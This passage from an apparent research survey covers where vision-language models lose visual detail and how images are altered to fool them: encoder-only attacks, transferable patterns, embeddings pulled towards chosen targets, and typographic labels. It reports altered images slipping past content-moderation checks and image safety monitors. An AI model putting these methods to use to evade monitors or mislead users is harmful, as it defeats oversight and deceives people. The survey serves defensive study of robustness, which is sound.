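| Task | CLIP alone | Full model | Blank image | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point between two photographs of a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 25% |
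| Match a part between two similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Choose the nearer of two objects | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 50% |
| Choose the picture in the same art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 50% |

On the depth task, giving the full model the picture raised its accuracy by only half a percentage point, although readouts of the encoder's output reached 85%. The same readouts still worked on the image tokens through most of the language model's layers, so the information was not lost at the connector. Fu and colleagues then trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time, and found that training the language model helped most.

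The comparison somewhat favours the encoders, because the program that compares embeddings has the dots' positions and the task built in. The full model has to find the dots, match them to the letters A to D and interpret the question, so part of the gap may come from difficulty following the instructions. Either way, the user gets a wrong answer even though the evidence for the right one is available inside the system.

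*Blinded by Language* also found that full models did worse than their own encoders at recognising objects, by 10–15% in accuracy. It attributes part of the difference to scoring, since a full model has to answer in text and can lose credit for how the answer is formatted. The full models did better than the encoders on counting and on relations between objects.

Fu and colleagues recognize that current encoders are inadequate for some tasks. People still judge three-dimensional shapes better than encoders do. When the representations in InternVL, one of the models they tested, were too poor for a task, its language model could not compensate for them.

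In another example, *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested whether models can tell how steeply a textured surface is tilted. The models did badly without training on the task. But when linear probes were trained on the visual tokens that a small Qwen2.5-VL model passes to its language model, they accounted for 83% of the variation in one measure of tilt and 99% in another. The information had survived both the encoder and the connector, and the models did reasonably well once they were trained on the task.

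### Copying out a coloured grid

Zhang and colleagues designed *Grid2Matrix* to test whether a model can register every detail of an image. The model receives a square grid of coloured cells and a key such as "white is 0, red is 1, blue is 2", and must write out the grid as numbers. The colours are arbitrary, so world knowledge doesn't help.

When the grids had three colours, GPT-5-mini copied 97% of the 6×6 grids perfectly but none of the 9×9 grids. Gemini 3 Flash copied 97% of the 9×9 grids perfectly but none of the 20×20 grids. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, like GPT-5-mini, had stopped producing perfect copies by 9×9.

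Requiring a perfect copy is a harsh test for large grids. A 20×20 grid has 400 cells, so a model that copied each cell correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would copy only about 2% of grids perfectly. Gemini still got 88% of the cells right at that size. Qwen3-VL got only 35% of the cells right in a 12×12 grid, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

The researchers then trained probes on the encoders of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, before the step that merges patches. Both probes correctly identified the colour of every cell in the 32×32 test grids, so the encoders had clearly preserved the colours. These grids have seven times as many cells as the 12×12 grids on which Qwen3-VL was almost guessing. There is no such measurement for GPT-5-mini and Gemini because their weights are not public.

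The probe had an easier task than the language model because it predicts all the cells at once, whereas the language model has to write them one after another without losing its place. In both open models, accuracy mostly fell towards the right and the bottom of the grid, as one would expect if the models gradually lost track. But losing track can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL got only 71% of the cells right even in 4×4 grids.

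At higher densities, the encoders had blind spots of their own. The Qwen3-VL probe got 72% of the cells right at 48×48 and 55% at 64×64, while the InternVL3.5 probe got 99% and 69%. The errors clustered in the same places at different grid sizes. Some of the Qwen3-VL encoder's weak areas were already present in SigLIP 2, the encoder it derives from.

Accuracy also depended on how the cells lined up with the encoder's patches. The 32×32 grid is a favourable case because each cell fills exactly one patch. The probes were less accurate when patch boundaries cut through cells. Similarly, a small character on a real page may be legible in one position but harder to recover a few pixels away.

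A better encoder did not always make a better full model. The largest InternVL3.5 model has a six-billion-parameter encoder, and a probe of that encoder recovered 48×48 grids perfectly. Yet the full model got 40% of cells right on 12×12 grids, while a smaller version with a weaker encoder got 46%. In the Qwen3-VL family, the larger models did better even though their encoder preserved less of the dense grids than the smaller models' encoder did.

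### Answers that ignore a change in the picture

Another way to test whether a model uses some evidence is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang blurred the part of each image that was relevant to the question. Zhang measured sensitivity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the model's probability distribution over the next token with the original image and Q is the distribution with the blurred one. The divergence is zero when blurring doesn't change the distribution.

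Zhang counted a model as insensitive on a question if this divergence was below 0.05. Across six open models and three tests, 40–97% of the questions fell below that threshold. The threshold still allows some change, because if blurring lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 80% on a yes-or-no question, the divergence is only about 0.04.

For 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive, Zhang trained a probe on each model's encoder to distinguish the blurred images from the originals. The probes were right 72–79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' most likely next token changed on only 2–11% of the same questions. The encoders therefore registered many changes that had no effect on the answers.

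That is not always a fault, because a dog may still be recognisable after blurring, and then the answer should stay the same. The probe only had to detect that something was blurred, which does not require the detail that the question asks about. Zhang chose the 83 questions because one of the models had barely reacted to them, so a low rate of change was to be expected. On a test that asks whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL made more errors on the questions where it was least sensitive, but on MMVP it made fewer errors on such questions.

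The models tended to be insensitive on the same questions. The average rank correlation between models was 0.40, and it remained positive between models from different families, which have different encoders and language models. A monitor built on a different model may therefore ignore some of the same evidence as the agent it watches.

In causal tracing, researchers corrupt a model's input, restore individual pieces of its internal state and measure how far each one brings back the original answer. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, found that the image tokens with the greatest effect often lay outside the object in question. Finding a fact in an object's own patches therefore does not show that the model uses those patches to answer.

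### What changes at the connector

Some information could also be lost at the connector. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined this in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. For each image, they listed the images with the most similar embeddings before the connector and again after it. About half of these neighbours changed in LLaVA and Idefics2, and almost 90% changed in Qwen2.5-VL.

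A connector can change an image's neighbours without losing information. When Li and colleagues used the embeddings to find other pictures of the same bird species, LLaVA's success rate within the top five results fell from 22% before the connector to 17% after it. Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 12% to 26%, even though its neighbours changed the most. Its connector seems to have rearranged the information more usefully.

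Li and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's patch embeddings from the connector's output, and treated large reconstruction errors as a sign that the connector had lost information. They compared these errors with the models' answers to questions about photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people, for which the part of the image containing the answer is known. LLaVA and Idefics2 answered less accurately when the errors in that part were larger, but Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship. When asked for the fifth number in one picture, LLaVA answered "18" instead of "8", and some of the largest reconstruction errors were on the digit 8.

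Li and colleagues acknowledge that a large reconstruction error may mean only that the reconstruction network learned poorly. Still, connectors that compress heavily probably lose some information. Idefics2 turns 576 patch embeddings into 64 tokens, which reduces about 664,000 numbers to 262,000. LLaVA's connector does not compress, and its reconstruction errors were by far the smallest.

### What a language model can rebuild

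A language model can sometimes make up for a weak encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested this with parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, which are often hard to recognise without the rest of the body. Patches in the encoder normally exchange information through attention. The researchers blocked attention between the patches showing the part and all other patches, then checked how highly the language model ranked the right word, such as "ear", at the part's patches.

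Blocking the exchange in the language model alone made little difference, because the encoder had already combined most of the relevant information. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model made the parts much harder to identify. With the exchange blocked only in the encoder, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 recovered most of the loss, because its language model combined the ear with the rest of the cat.

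How much a model recovered depended on which encoder layers were blocked. When Takishita and colleagues blocked only the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, the larger LLaVA recovered fully, but smaller models did not. Nothing fully compensated for blocking the first six layers, which extract simple visual features.

This is consistent with the proofs about merged inputs. The other patches still contained the rest of the cat, so the language model could identify the ear from information it had received.

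Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, followed the visual information further, into the language model itself, mainly in LLaVA-OneVision. At each layer, a language model stores vectors for every image token and uses them when it processes the question and writes the answer. The best of these vectors did better than the connector's output on all six tasks tested, which included outlining objects and matching parts between pictures. On outlining objects, performance rose over roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and then fell steeply, probably because the later layers are mostly devoted to producing text.

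The image usually comes before the question, so the model computes these vectors without knowing what the user will ask. It therefore cannot selectively preserve the details that the question is about. Liu and colleagues found that placing a short text before the image improved the vectors on three tasks.

Liu and colleagues also found that training an encoder as part of a full model can make its output less useful. The original SigLIP encoder did better on all six tasks than the version in LLaVA-OneVision, whose output was measured after the connector. In *Grid2Matrix*, such training instead raised the probe's accuracy on SigLIP 2 from 75% to 100% on 32×32 grids. The two studies used different tasks, and Liu and colleagues' measurement includes any loss at the connector. The training may also favour whatever appears in its data, which for Qwen3-VL included charts, tables and documents.

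### Which failures begin where

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked models about properties of objects, such as colour, material and shape. When a model answered wrongly, they used probes to check whether the correct property was present in its internal state. They estimated that it was present but unused in 84% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of Qwen's. Allowing for the probes' own mistakes, they put the lowest plausible figures at 78% and 61%. A missing representation would then account for at most 22% of LLaVA's errors and 39% of Qwen's.

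These shares apply to properties that captions often mention, which CLIP-style training rewards an encoder for preserving. The shares could be quite different for an arrow's direction or a decimal point's exact position.

The quality of the encoder still matters, but it predicts the quality of the full model only moderately well. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, combined 70 encoders with each of three small language models. An encoder's linear-probe score had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.59 with the full model's average performance. The correlation was 0.82 to 0.90 for a measure of how well the encoder's similarities between images matched the language model's similarities between their captions. The full model's performance therefore seems to depend both on how much information the encoder preserves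 and on how well its representations match the language model's.

Some errors that look visual arise even later. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model could recognise the subject of a picture and then whether it could answer a factual question about it. One model mistook the Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City and so placed it in Beijing. In another case, the model correctly identified a pale tussock moth but gave the wrong native region. A better encoder might help with the first error but not the second, because the model had already recognised the moth.

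The measurements suggest that the encoder loses information mainly when the detail is very fine. Dense grids are the clearest example, because even a probe trained to recover them could not do so fully, and the weak areas stayed in fixed places. The collapse of text recognition in crowded images is a similar example. The encoders of the open models usually preserved enough information to read grids of up to 32×32 cells, match points, judge depth and tilt, and name common properties, and the main problem in these tasks arose after the encoder.

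Orientation, which MMVP began with, is less settled. CLIP does badly on it both in its summary embedding and when matching captions, but neither test measures what the individual patch embeddings contain. Training a probe on the patch embeddings of CLIP-blind pairs would test this more directly.

The location of the failure also affects whether another model could catch it. A monitor that receives the same embeddings as the language model could still report a price that the encoder preserved but the language model failed to use. If the encoder lost the price, the monitor would need another view of the page.

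## Attacks computed on the image encoder alone

The failures measured so far came from ordinary pictures. An attacker with a copy of the encoder can also make pictures that it misreads, without knowing anything about the language model connected to it. Researchers have tried this on open models with a known encoder and on commercial products whose encoders are secret.

### Turning the patch embeddings away from their clean values

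Mei and colleagues designed VEAttack to change the encoder's output as much as possible while changing the pixels very little. Let v be the image, δ the change to its pixels, f(v) the encoder's patch embeddings and ε the perturbation budget. VEAttack looks for the δ that makes

cos( f(v + δ), f(v) )

as small as possible while staying within ε. A program lowers this similarity in 100 small steps, each time shifting the pixels in the direction that turns the embeddings further from their clean values.

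The attacker needs only the encoder. The attacker tries only to make the model's output stop matching the picture, without choosing what the model will describe instead.

Some earlier attacks targeted CLIP's summary embedding of the whole image. But the language model in LLaVA-1.5 receives only the patch embeddings, so an attack on the summary affects it indirectly. Mei and colleagues show that, for disturbances of equal size, attacking the summary changes the language model's input by at most about 3/√n as much as attacking the patch embeddings directly, where n is the number of patches. With 256 patches, that is 3/16, or about 19%.

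The difference in the final output was smaller, because even the indirect attack did a lot of damage. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, it cut the captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5, and the attack on the patches cut it to 7.1. Attacking both at once was slightly less effective than attacking the patches alone, cutting the score to 10.5, presumably because part of the effort went into the summary.

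The captioning score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption's phrases match those that people wrote for the same picture, and it can exceed 100. The table gives average scores for three open models, OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, at a budget of 4/255. The last column is for VT-Attack, an earlier gray-box attack that ran for ten times as many steps.

| Task | Clean score | Score under VEAttack | Fall under VEAttack | Fall under VT-Attack |
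|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | 104.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% | 82.8% |
| Captions (Flickr30k) | 71.6 | 5.1 | 92.9% | 81.0% |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 33.3% | 8.1% | 75.7% | 69.4% |
| General questions about images (VQAv2) | 66.2% | 36.3% | 45.2% | 59.9% |

After the attack, the captions had almost nothing in common with human-written ones. Halving the attack budget to 2/255 made little difference, and the models' COCO score still fell by 90.6%.

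The drop in question-answering accuracy depends heavily on the test. The 75.7% fall is for TextVQA, where the models answered only a third of the questions correctly before the attack. On VQAv2 they kept more than half their accuracy, and VT-Attack did more damage. Mei and colleagues suggest that a model answering a question relies more on the question's wording and less on the image. Guessing probably also helps, because many VQAv2 questions have a yes-or-no answer.

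An attacker can do most of the damage to these models through the encoder alone, though access to the rest of the model helps somewhat. A white-box attack that used the language model and the correct answers reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on TextVQA to zero, compared with 10.1% for VEAttack. The white-box attack took 38 hours of computation, and VEAttack took about 7.

Mei and colleagues computed the attack on OpenAI's CLIP, which all three models contain. The attack was much weaker on models with other encoders, even with a perturbation budget of 16/255. MiniGPT-4's COCO score fell by 43%, but the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL fell by only 5–6%. Qwen-VL's encoder is a larger relative of CLIP, so the attack did not always transfer well within the same family of encoders. Attacks transferred better when they were computed on versions of CLIP trained to resist such attacks, which complicates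 efforts to repair the encoder.

### One pattern for many images and encoders

VEAttack needs a new calculation for every picture. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a single pattern of pixel changes that would work on any picture and on encoders they had not used to compute it.

They collected 64 public CLIP-style encoders as surrogates. At each step, their program selected 16 of these, favouring those that the current pattern fooled least, and adjusted the pattern to push their embeddings further from the clean values. This should make the pattern less likely to depend on the quirks of a few encoders. The perturbation budget was 12/255, three times the larger budget in the main VEAttack tests.

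Huang and colleagues added the finished pattern to every image in eight classification tests and ran nine encoders from outside the pool on the altered images. They define the attack success rate as the share of the original accuracy that is lost, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The rate averaged 75.6% and ranged from 57.1% to 97.8% across the tests. A pattern computed on one surrogate encoder reached 48.4%, and a pool of 16 raised this to 69.2%, so most of the gain came from the first 15 encoders added.

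The nine encoders were new to the attack but related to encoders in the pool. One, for example, was trained on a dataset called MetaCLIP, as was a smaller encoder in the pool.

The pattern was less reliable against full vision-language models. On COCO captions, the score fell by 64% for BLIP-2 and 53% for a small OpenFlamingo model, but by about 30% for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. When MiniGPT-4 answered questions about photographs taken by blind people, its accuracy fell by 4%. The drop in the encoder's own classification accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of the damage to a particular full model.

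Many of the patterns look like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, yet CLIP encoders match them with unrelated ideas such as cheese. Patterns computed on encoders trained on satellite images look like satellite images. The weakness seems to depend partly on an encoder's training data, so two encoders with no weights in common could share it if they were trained on similar data.

### Making a model perceive a chosen picture

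An attacker can also pull an image's embedding towards a chosen target, so that the system responds as if the image showed the target. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) named a target category in words and used a single public CLIP model to compute one pattern that pulls the embeddings of many images towards that category. They reported success rates of up to 80% on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which are now old models.

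Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested much newer products, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, deliberately avoided inventing a new attack. They used a standard optimisation method on several public CLIP models at once, an approach that dates from 2016. If s is the picture that people see and t is the target, the method looks for an image x that makes

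Σᵢ cos( fᵢ(x), fᵢ(t) )

as large as possible while staying within the budget of s. Each fᵢ is one of the public encoders. The target can be another picture or a phrase, because CLIP places both in the same space. The usual budget was 8/255.

Zhang and colleagues work out the most such an attack could achieve by imagining an attacker, called a perception oracle, with complete control over what the model perceives. The oracle chooses one picture for people to see and another for the model to receive, and in some settings also chooses the question. The model then behaves exactly as it would if given the second picture.

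In one test, the user asked whether to buy a $50 entry-level watch or a $440 Casio G-Shock, and all the models recommended the Casio. Zhang and colleagues then altered the picture of the cheap watch so that its embedding moved towards that of a $10,000 Rolex, and all the models recommended the cheap watch instead. The models' advice was reasonable given what they perceived in the altered picture.

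For this reason, alignment training, which aims to make a model helpful, honest and unwilling to cause harm, offers little protection. An honest model reports what it perceives, so the attacker does not need it to lie or break a rule. The user sees a different picture and takes the report as a description of that picture. A model with a good reputation is more useful to the attacker because people are more likely to believe it.

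The oracle also has limits, and a real attack of this type cannot achieve anything the oracle could not. For example, no picture would make an honest model with access to the news say that Elon Musk died today. But an attacker who controls the question could show readers a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, make the model perceive a photograph of Musk, and ask "Who is it?" The model would truthfully answer "Elon Musk", and readers would wrongly conclude that he had died.

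### What the production models got wrong

Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 22–100% over hundreds of attacks, but this range combines two very different tests. The low end comes from a test of recognising people. The researchers altered a photograph of each of ten public figures towards each of the other nine, producing 90 images. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the intended wrong person in 22.2% of cases and Grok 4.2 in 54.4%. The test excluded Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 because they decline to identify people in images.

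The four models tested failed to name the right person in 84–96% of cases. Hiding who is in a picture was therefore much easier than making a model recognise a particular person.

The highest rates come from content moderation. Several image generators refused every request to edit certain pictures but accepted 70–100% of the same requests once the researchers had altered the pictures. The generated images usually still showed the original subject. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the part of the system that approves requests relies on the embedding, while the part that draws the image works from the visible content. If so, the attack disabled the check without affecting the part that draws the image.

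In another test, the researchers took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the moon landing, and altered them towards the phrase "fake news". They asked each model five times whether each event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of its answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%.

These answers are harder to interpret than the choice of watch. In one, ChatGPT said that the image appeared altered or synthetic. The file had been altered, although the event was real. A model that detected the alteration could give the same answer as one that perceived the image as "fake news". Comparing these results with those from random noise of the same strength would help to distinguish the two explanations.

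The consequences can be more serious than a bad purchase. In one test, the researchers altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause major birth defects, so that an image encoder would read it as a supplement for pregnant women. Five of the six models said in all five trials that the product was safe to take during pregnancy. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning.

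### Printed words and other clues

The altered picture of the drug needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual, because the packaging had prominent text. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. It could succeed when they altered the whole screenshot, including the words.

Even then, the model read the original headline correctly when the researchers asked what the article said about the person. The encoder's output must still have contained the headline, so the altered screenshot and the target picture had not become merged inputs in the strict sense. The attack had changed which information the model used to answer a different question.

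An agent that works from screenshots usually has a lot of text in view, so attack success rates measured on photographs may overstate its risk. But a manipulated product photograph on a shopping page can affect a choice even when the model reads the surrounding text correctly, as in the choice between watches.

A second source of evidence helps only if it doesn't have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tried reverse image search, which finds web pages with similar pictures. When they searched with a photograph of Donald Trump that had been altered so that an image encoder would match it to Elon Musk, Google returned results about Musk. An agent that used this search to check its initial identification would have wrongly confirmed it.

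Long answers sometimes revealed the attack. When the researchers altered a picture of worn, unbranded shoes, Grok recommended the shoes but called them Nike Air Jordans. A user who looked at the picture could notice the mistake. A monitor that received only the answer would have less evidence of an attack, because a recommendation for Air Jordans is not suspicious in itself.

The researchers chose their source and target pictures by hand, so the reported rates do not apply to randomly chosen pairs. A real attacker could also choose pictures by hand, and could test several versions privately before publishing one that worked. The reported rates may be too low for such an attacker.

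### More reasoning did not correct the misperception

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested a stronger method, O-Attack, on more models. Earlier attacks usually matched the target only in the surrogate's final layer. O-Attack uses several late layers of CLIP's image and text encoders and randomly switches off parts of them while computing the attack. It also penalises changes that work well on one surrogate but poorly on another. These steps should make the attack less dependent on the peculiarities of any single model.

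The test paired 1,000 photographs with random target photographs, which avoids the problem of choosing targets by hand. At a budget of 16/255, O-Attack averaged a 77.1% success rate across ten commercial models, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier attack. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4 and ranged from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok 4.3.

The altered images also affected answers to questions the attack was not designed for. On a sample from VQAv2, the average accuracy of six of these models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%.

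Nie and colleagues then varied how much GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned before they answered. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the attacks' success rate. For GPT-5.5, the rate was 64% with no reasoning and 70% with high effort, though the six-point rise may be due to chance.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with a different attack and 1,000 image pairs. The table compares success rates for the standard and reasoning versions of three models.

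| Model | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 51.0% |

Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the attack corrupting the visual evidence before the reasoning starts. That fits the data-processing inequality, since reasoning cannot restore information that the representation has lost. But the headline example suggests that some of the original information often survives. In those cases, more reasoning could help in principle if it led the model to examine the conflicting evidence. In these tests, the models mostly had to describe a picture, without any instruction to doubt it.

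The result is directly relevant to monitors that receive images. Nie and colleagues gave models unsafe pictures and asked whether each picture belonged to a given category of unsafe content. The attack reduced GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models often justified their wrong answers by describing harmless scenes.

### Budgets, judges and the choice of models

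O-Attack's success depends largely on the budget. Across the six models tested at several budgets, its average success rate was 81.4% at 16/255 but 47.7% at 8/255. On Kimi K2.5, the rate fell from 79.7% to 25%. Zhang and colleagues found that even budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 can leave visible traces in high-resolution images, so these figures are not success rates for invisible changes.

The results also depend on how success was defined. Nie and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both had the attacked model caption both the altered image and the target. A language model then scored the captions' similarity from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. A caption could therefore pass without being fully correct about the target. An attack that made the model miss the original scene but describe a third scene would count as a failure.

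The two studies give a rough idea of how much such rates vary, because both tested M-Attack, an older method, on two of the same models with the same budget and surrogates. On Kimi K2.5, Nie and colleagues measured 49.5% and Yuan and colleagues 39.4%. On GLM-4.6V, Nie and colleagues measured 52.2% and Yuan and colleagues 62.2%. A gap of ten points between studies is therefore weak evidence that one attack is stronger or one model safer.

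Similar names can also refer to different models. The references in Nie and colleagues' study suggest that "Claude 4.6" is Sonnet 4.6 and "Gemini 3.1" is Flash-Lite, both smaller than the models Zhang and colleagues attacked.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success rates of up to 93% on a group of models that includes Gemini 3.5 Flash, without sending the target any queries beforehand. The 93% is their best result, so it is not comparable with O-Attack's average. The developers have since released newer models, on which the rates may differ. But attacks of this type worked on several successive generations, so a new release alone is not a good reason to expect immunity.

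### How far transfer shows a shared weakness

A picture computed on CLIP may fool a commercial model because that model uses the same encoder or has learned similar features. It may also work because the attack adds enough of the target picture for any capable vision system to detect it. The success rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A test with known encoders is more informative. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacked shopping agents that had to buy the cheaper of two products. They altered only the picture of the expensive product, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. An agent built on Qwen-VL chose the expensive product in 82% of 200 scenarios, compared with 4% when the picture was unaltered and 7% when it was altered with random noise.

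They then tried the attack with other encoders:

| Encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP | 52% |
| SigLIP | 45% |
| InternViT | 39% |

The rates for the last three encoders are roughly halfway between the first encoder's rate, expected if all four had exactly the same weakness, and the rate for random noise, expected if they had nothing in common. This suggests that the encoders share the weakness only in part. EVA-CLIP and SigLIP are variants of CLIP, so even closely related encoders seem to differ considerably.

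Qian and Kang describe this comparison as preliminary. Their attack uses the language models in its surrogates as well as the encoder, adjusting the picture so that those models choose the expensive product. It also assumes that the attacker knows the layout of the screen. Some of the drop may therefore come from differences outside the encoder. In some of the successful attacks, the agent read the price correctly but still justified its choice, for example by saying that a $499 item looked like the basic option. Such explanations may not reflect the actual cause of the choice, but the agent would not give them if the encoder had simply lost the price.

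Other results also point to a partial overlap. VEAttack, computed on ordinary CLIP, barely affected Qwen-VL. Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded on 77% of images for Claude Opus 4.6 when they used three surrogates but on only 23% when they used one. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 45% to 6%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared ten vision encoders on the same image and found that the encoders focused on quite different regions. An attack computed on one encoder may thus put much of its perturbation into parts of the image that matter little to another.

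The overlap is still large enough for a good attack to exploit. O-Attack had a 60% success rate with a single surrogate. On Gemma 3, it reached 71% with three surrogates, while Yuan and colleagues' method had reached 28%. A low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a robust model.

Zhang and colleagues note that images designed to make a model misrecognise a scene transfer to other models much better than images designed to make it break its rules or follow hidden instructions, which transfer unreliably. This would make sense if models from different companies represent scenes in similar ways but respond to instructions differently.

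When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's changes, they found recognisable outlines from the target picture, which gives some support to the idea that these attacks add part of that picture to the image. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such visible features help their images to transfer. The models may then be responding far too strongly to something that is really in the image. They describe what a person sees only as a faint texture over the original scene.

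For a monitor, the cause matters less than how often the same image fools both models. At 16/255, O-Attack succeeded on 77.2% of images for GPT-5.4 and 81.6% for Claude 4.6. These rates add up to 158.8%, so if both models received the same images, at least 58.8% of the images fooled both. Using a monitor from a different company would not have prevented those shared misses. At 8/255, the rates were 52% and 40%, which add up to less than 100%, so they do not guarantee any overlap. If the failures were independent, about 21% of the images would fool both models, and any shared weakness would raise that number.

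## Tests of words placed in a scene

Unlike the attacks described so far, which need a copy of an encoder and some computation, a typographic attack needs only readable words. Someone places them in a scene or image so that a model responds to the words instead of what the picture shows. Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported the effect in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), soon after CLIP's release. They stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The Decoder, a news site, describes a similar picture in which the word "pizza" made CLIP classify a dog as a pizza.

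Goh and colleagues also found neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to writing associated with it. One responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Dollar signs on a picture of a poodle led CLIP to classify the dog as a piggy bank.

### Why a written word can outweigh an object

A photograph of an iPod often has a caption containing "iPod", and so does a photograph of a box or shop sign with that word on it. An encoder that registers the word can match either photograph to its caption, so CLIP's training rewards reading. It rewards distinguishing the word from the object much less, because a batch seldom contains both a caption about an iPod and one about an apple labelled "iPod". Lo found a similarly weak incentive when analysing captions that swap colours between objects.

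CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with the embedding of each candidate caption. The invented scores below show how a label could change the result.

| Candidate caption | Plain apple | Apple labelled "iPod" |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of an apple" | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| "a photo of an iPod" | 0.19 | 0.29 |

CLIP multiplies these scores by about 100 before converting them into probabilities, so a small difference in score becomes a large difference in probability. For the plain apple, "apple" scores 0.10 higher than "iPod", which gives it a probability above 99.9%. With the label, the score for "apple" falls only slightly, but "iPod" now scores 0.04 higher, which gives it a probability of about 98%.

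If the list also contained "an apple with a label that reads iPod", with a score of 0.33, CLIP would give that caption a probability of about 98%. People who experimented with CLIP found that more explicit captions greatly reduced such errors. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) also gives two examples in which CLIP correctly distinguished the contents of a picture from text added to it.

CLIP therefore encodes the labelled apple differently from a real iPod and registers the written word, but it fails to separate a thing from a word about it. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) pasted wrong words onto pictures and trained linear probes on CLIP's summary embedding. The probes identified the written word more than 99% of the time in every model tested.

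The look of the lettering could help a model judge whether a word names the product it appears on, since a scribbled note is less likely to do so than a printed logo. But when Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, tested 15 full vision-language models on 26 fonts, the models read the words almost perfectly but were bad at recognising the font style. A little extra training on synthetic examples substantially improved one open model, so the cause is probably a gap in the training data.

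### Handwritten notes beside everyday objects

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated handwritten word on a sticky note beside the object. They made a clean copy of each photograph by covering the writing with the note's colour. They then tested whether an encoder matched each version to the object's name or to the handwritten word.

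Across 99 encoders, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Typed words, which the researchers inserted digitally in place of the handwriting, lowered it by 36 points. The accuracy of the OpenAI encoder used in LLaVA fell from 99% to 34%. Random guessing would give 50%, so this encoder chose the word on the note in about two-thirds of the photographs.

The average loss understates the problem for encoders that can read. Thirteen of the 99, all trained on comparatively little data, lost less than one point or improved slightly, presumably because they had never learned to read the notes. Without them, the average loss would be about 30 points. Their resistance isn't very useful, since they also recognised fewer objects in the clean photographs.

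Training data made a large difference even between encoders of the same size and design. With the notes visible, an encoder trained on a large unfiltered collection scored 89%, while one trained only on the images from that collection that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as well matched to their captions scored 71%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filtering passed on CLIP's weakness. If so, an encoder can inherit this blind spot without sharing any weights with CLIP.

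The researchers also gave full vision-language models the same two choices. The table shows some of the results, with the LLaVA encoder's own score for comparison.

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
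| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

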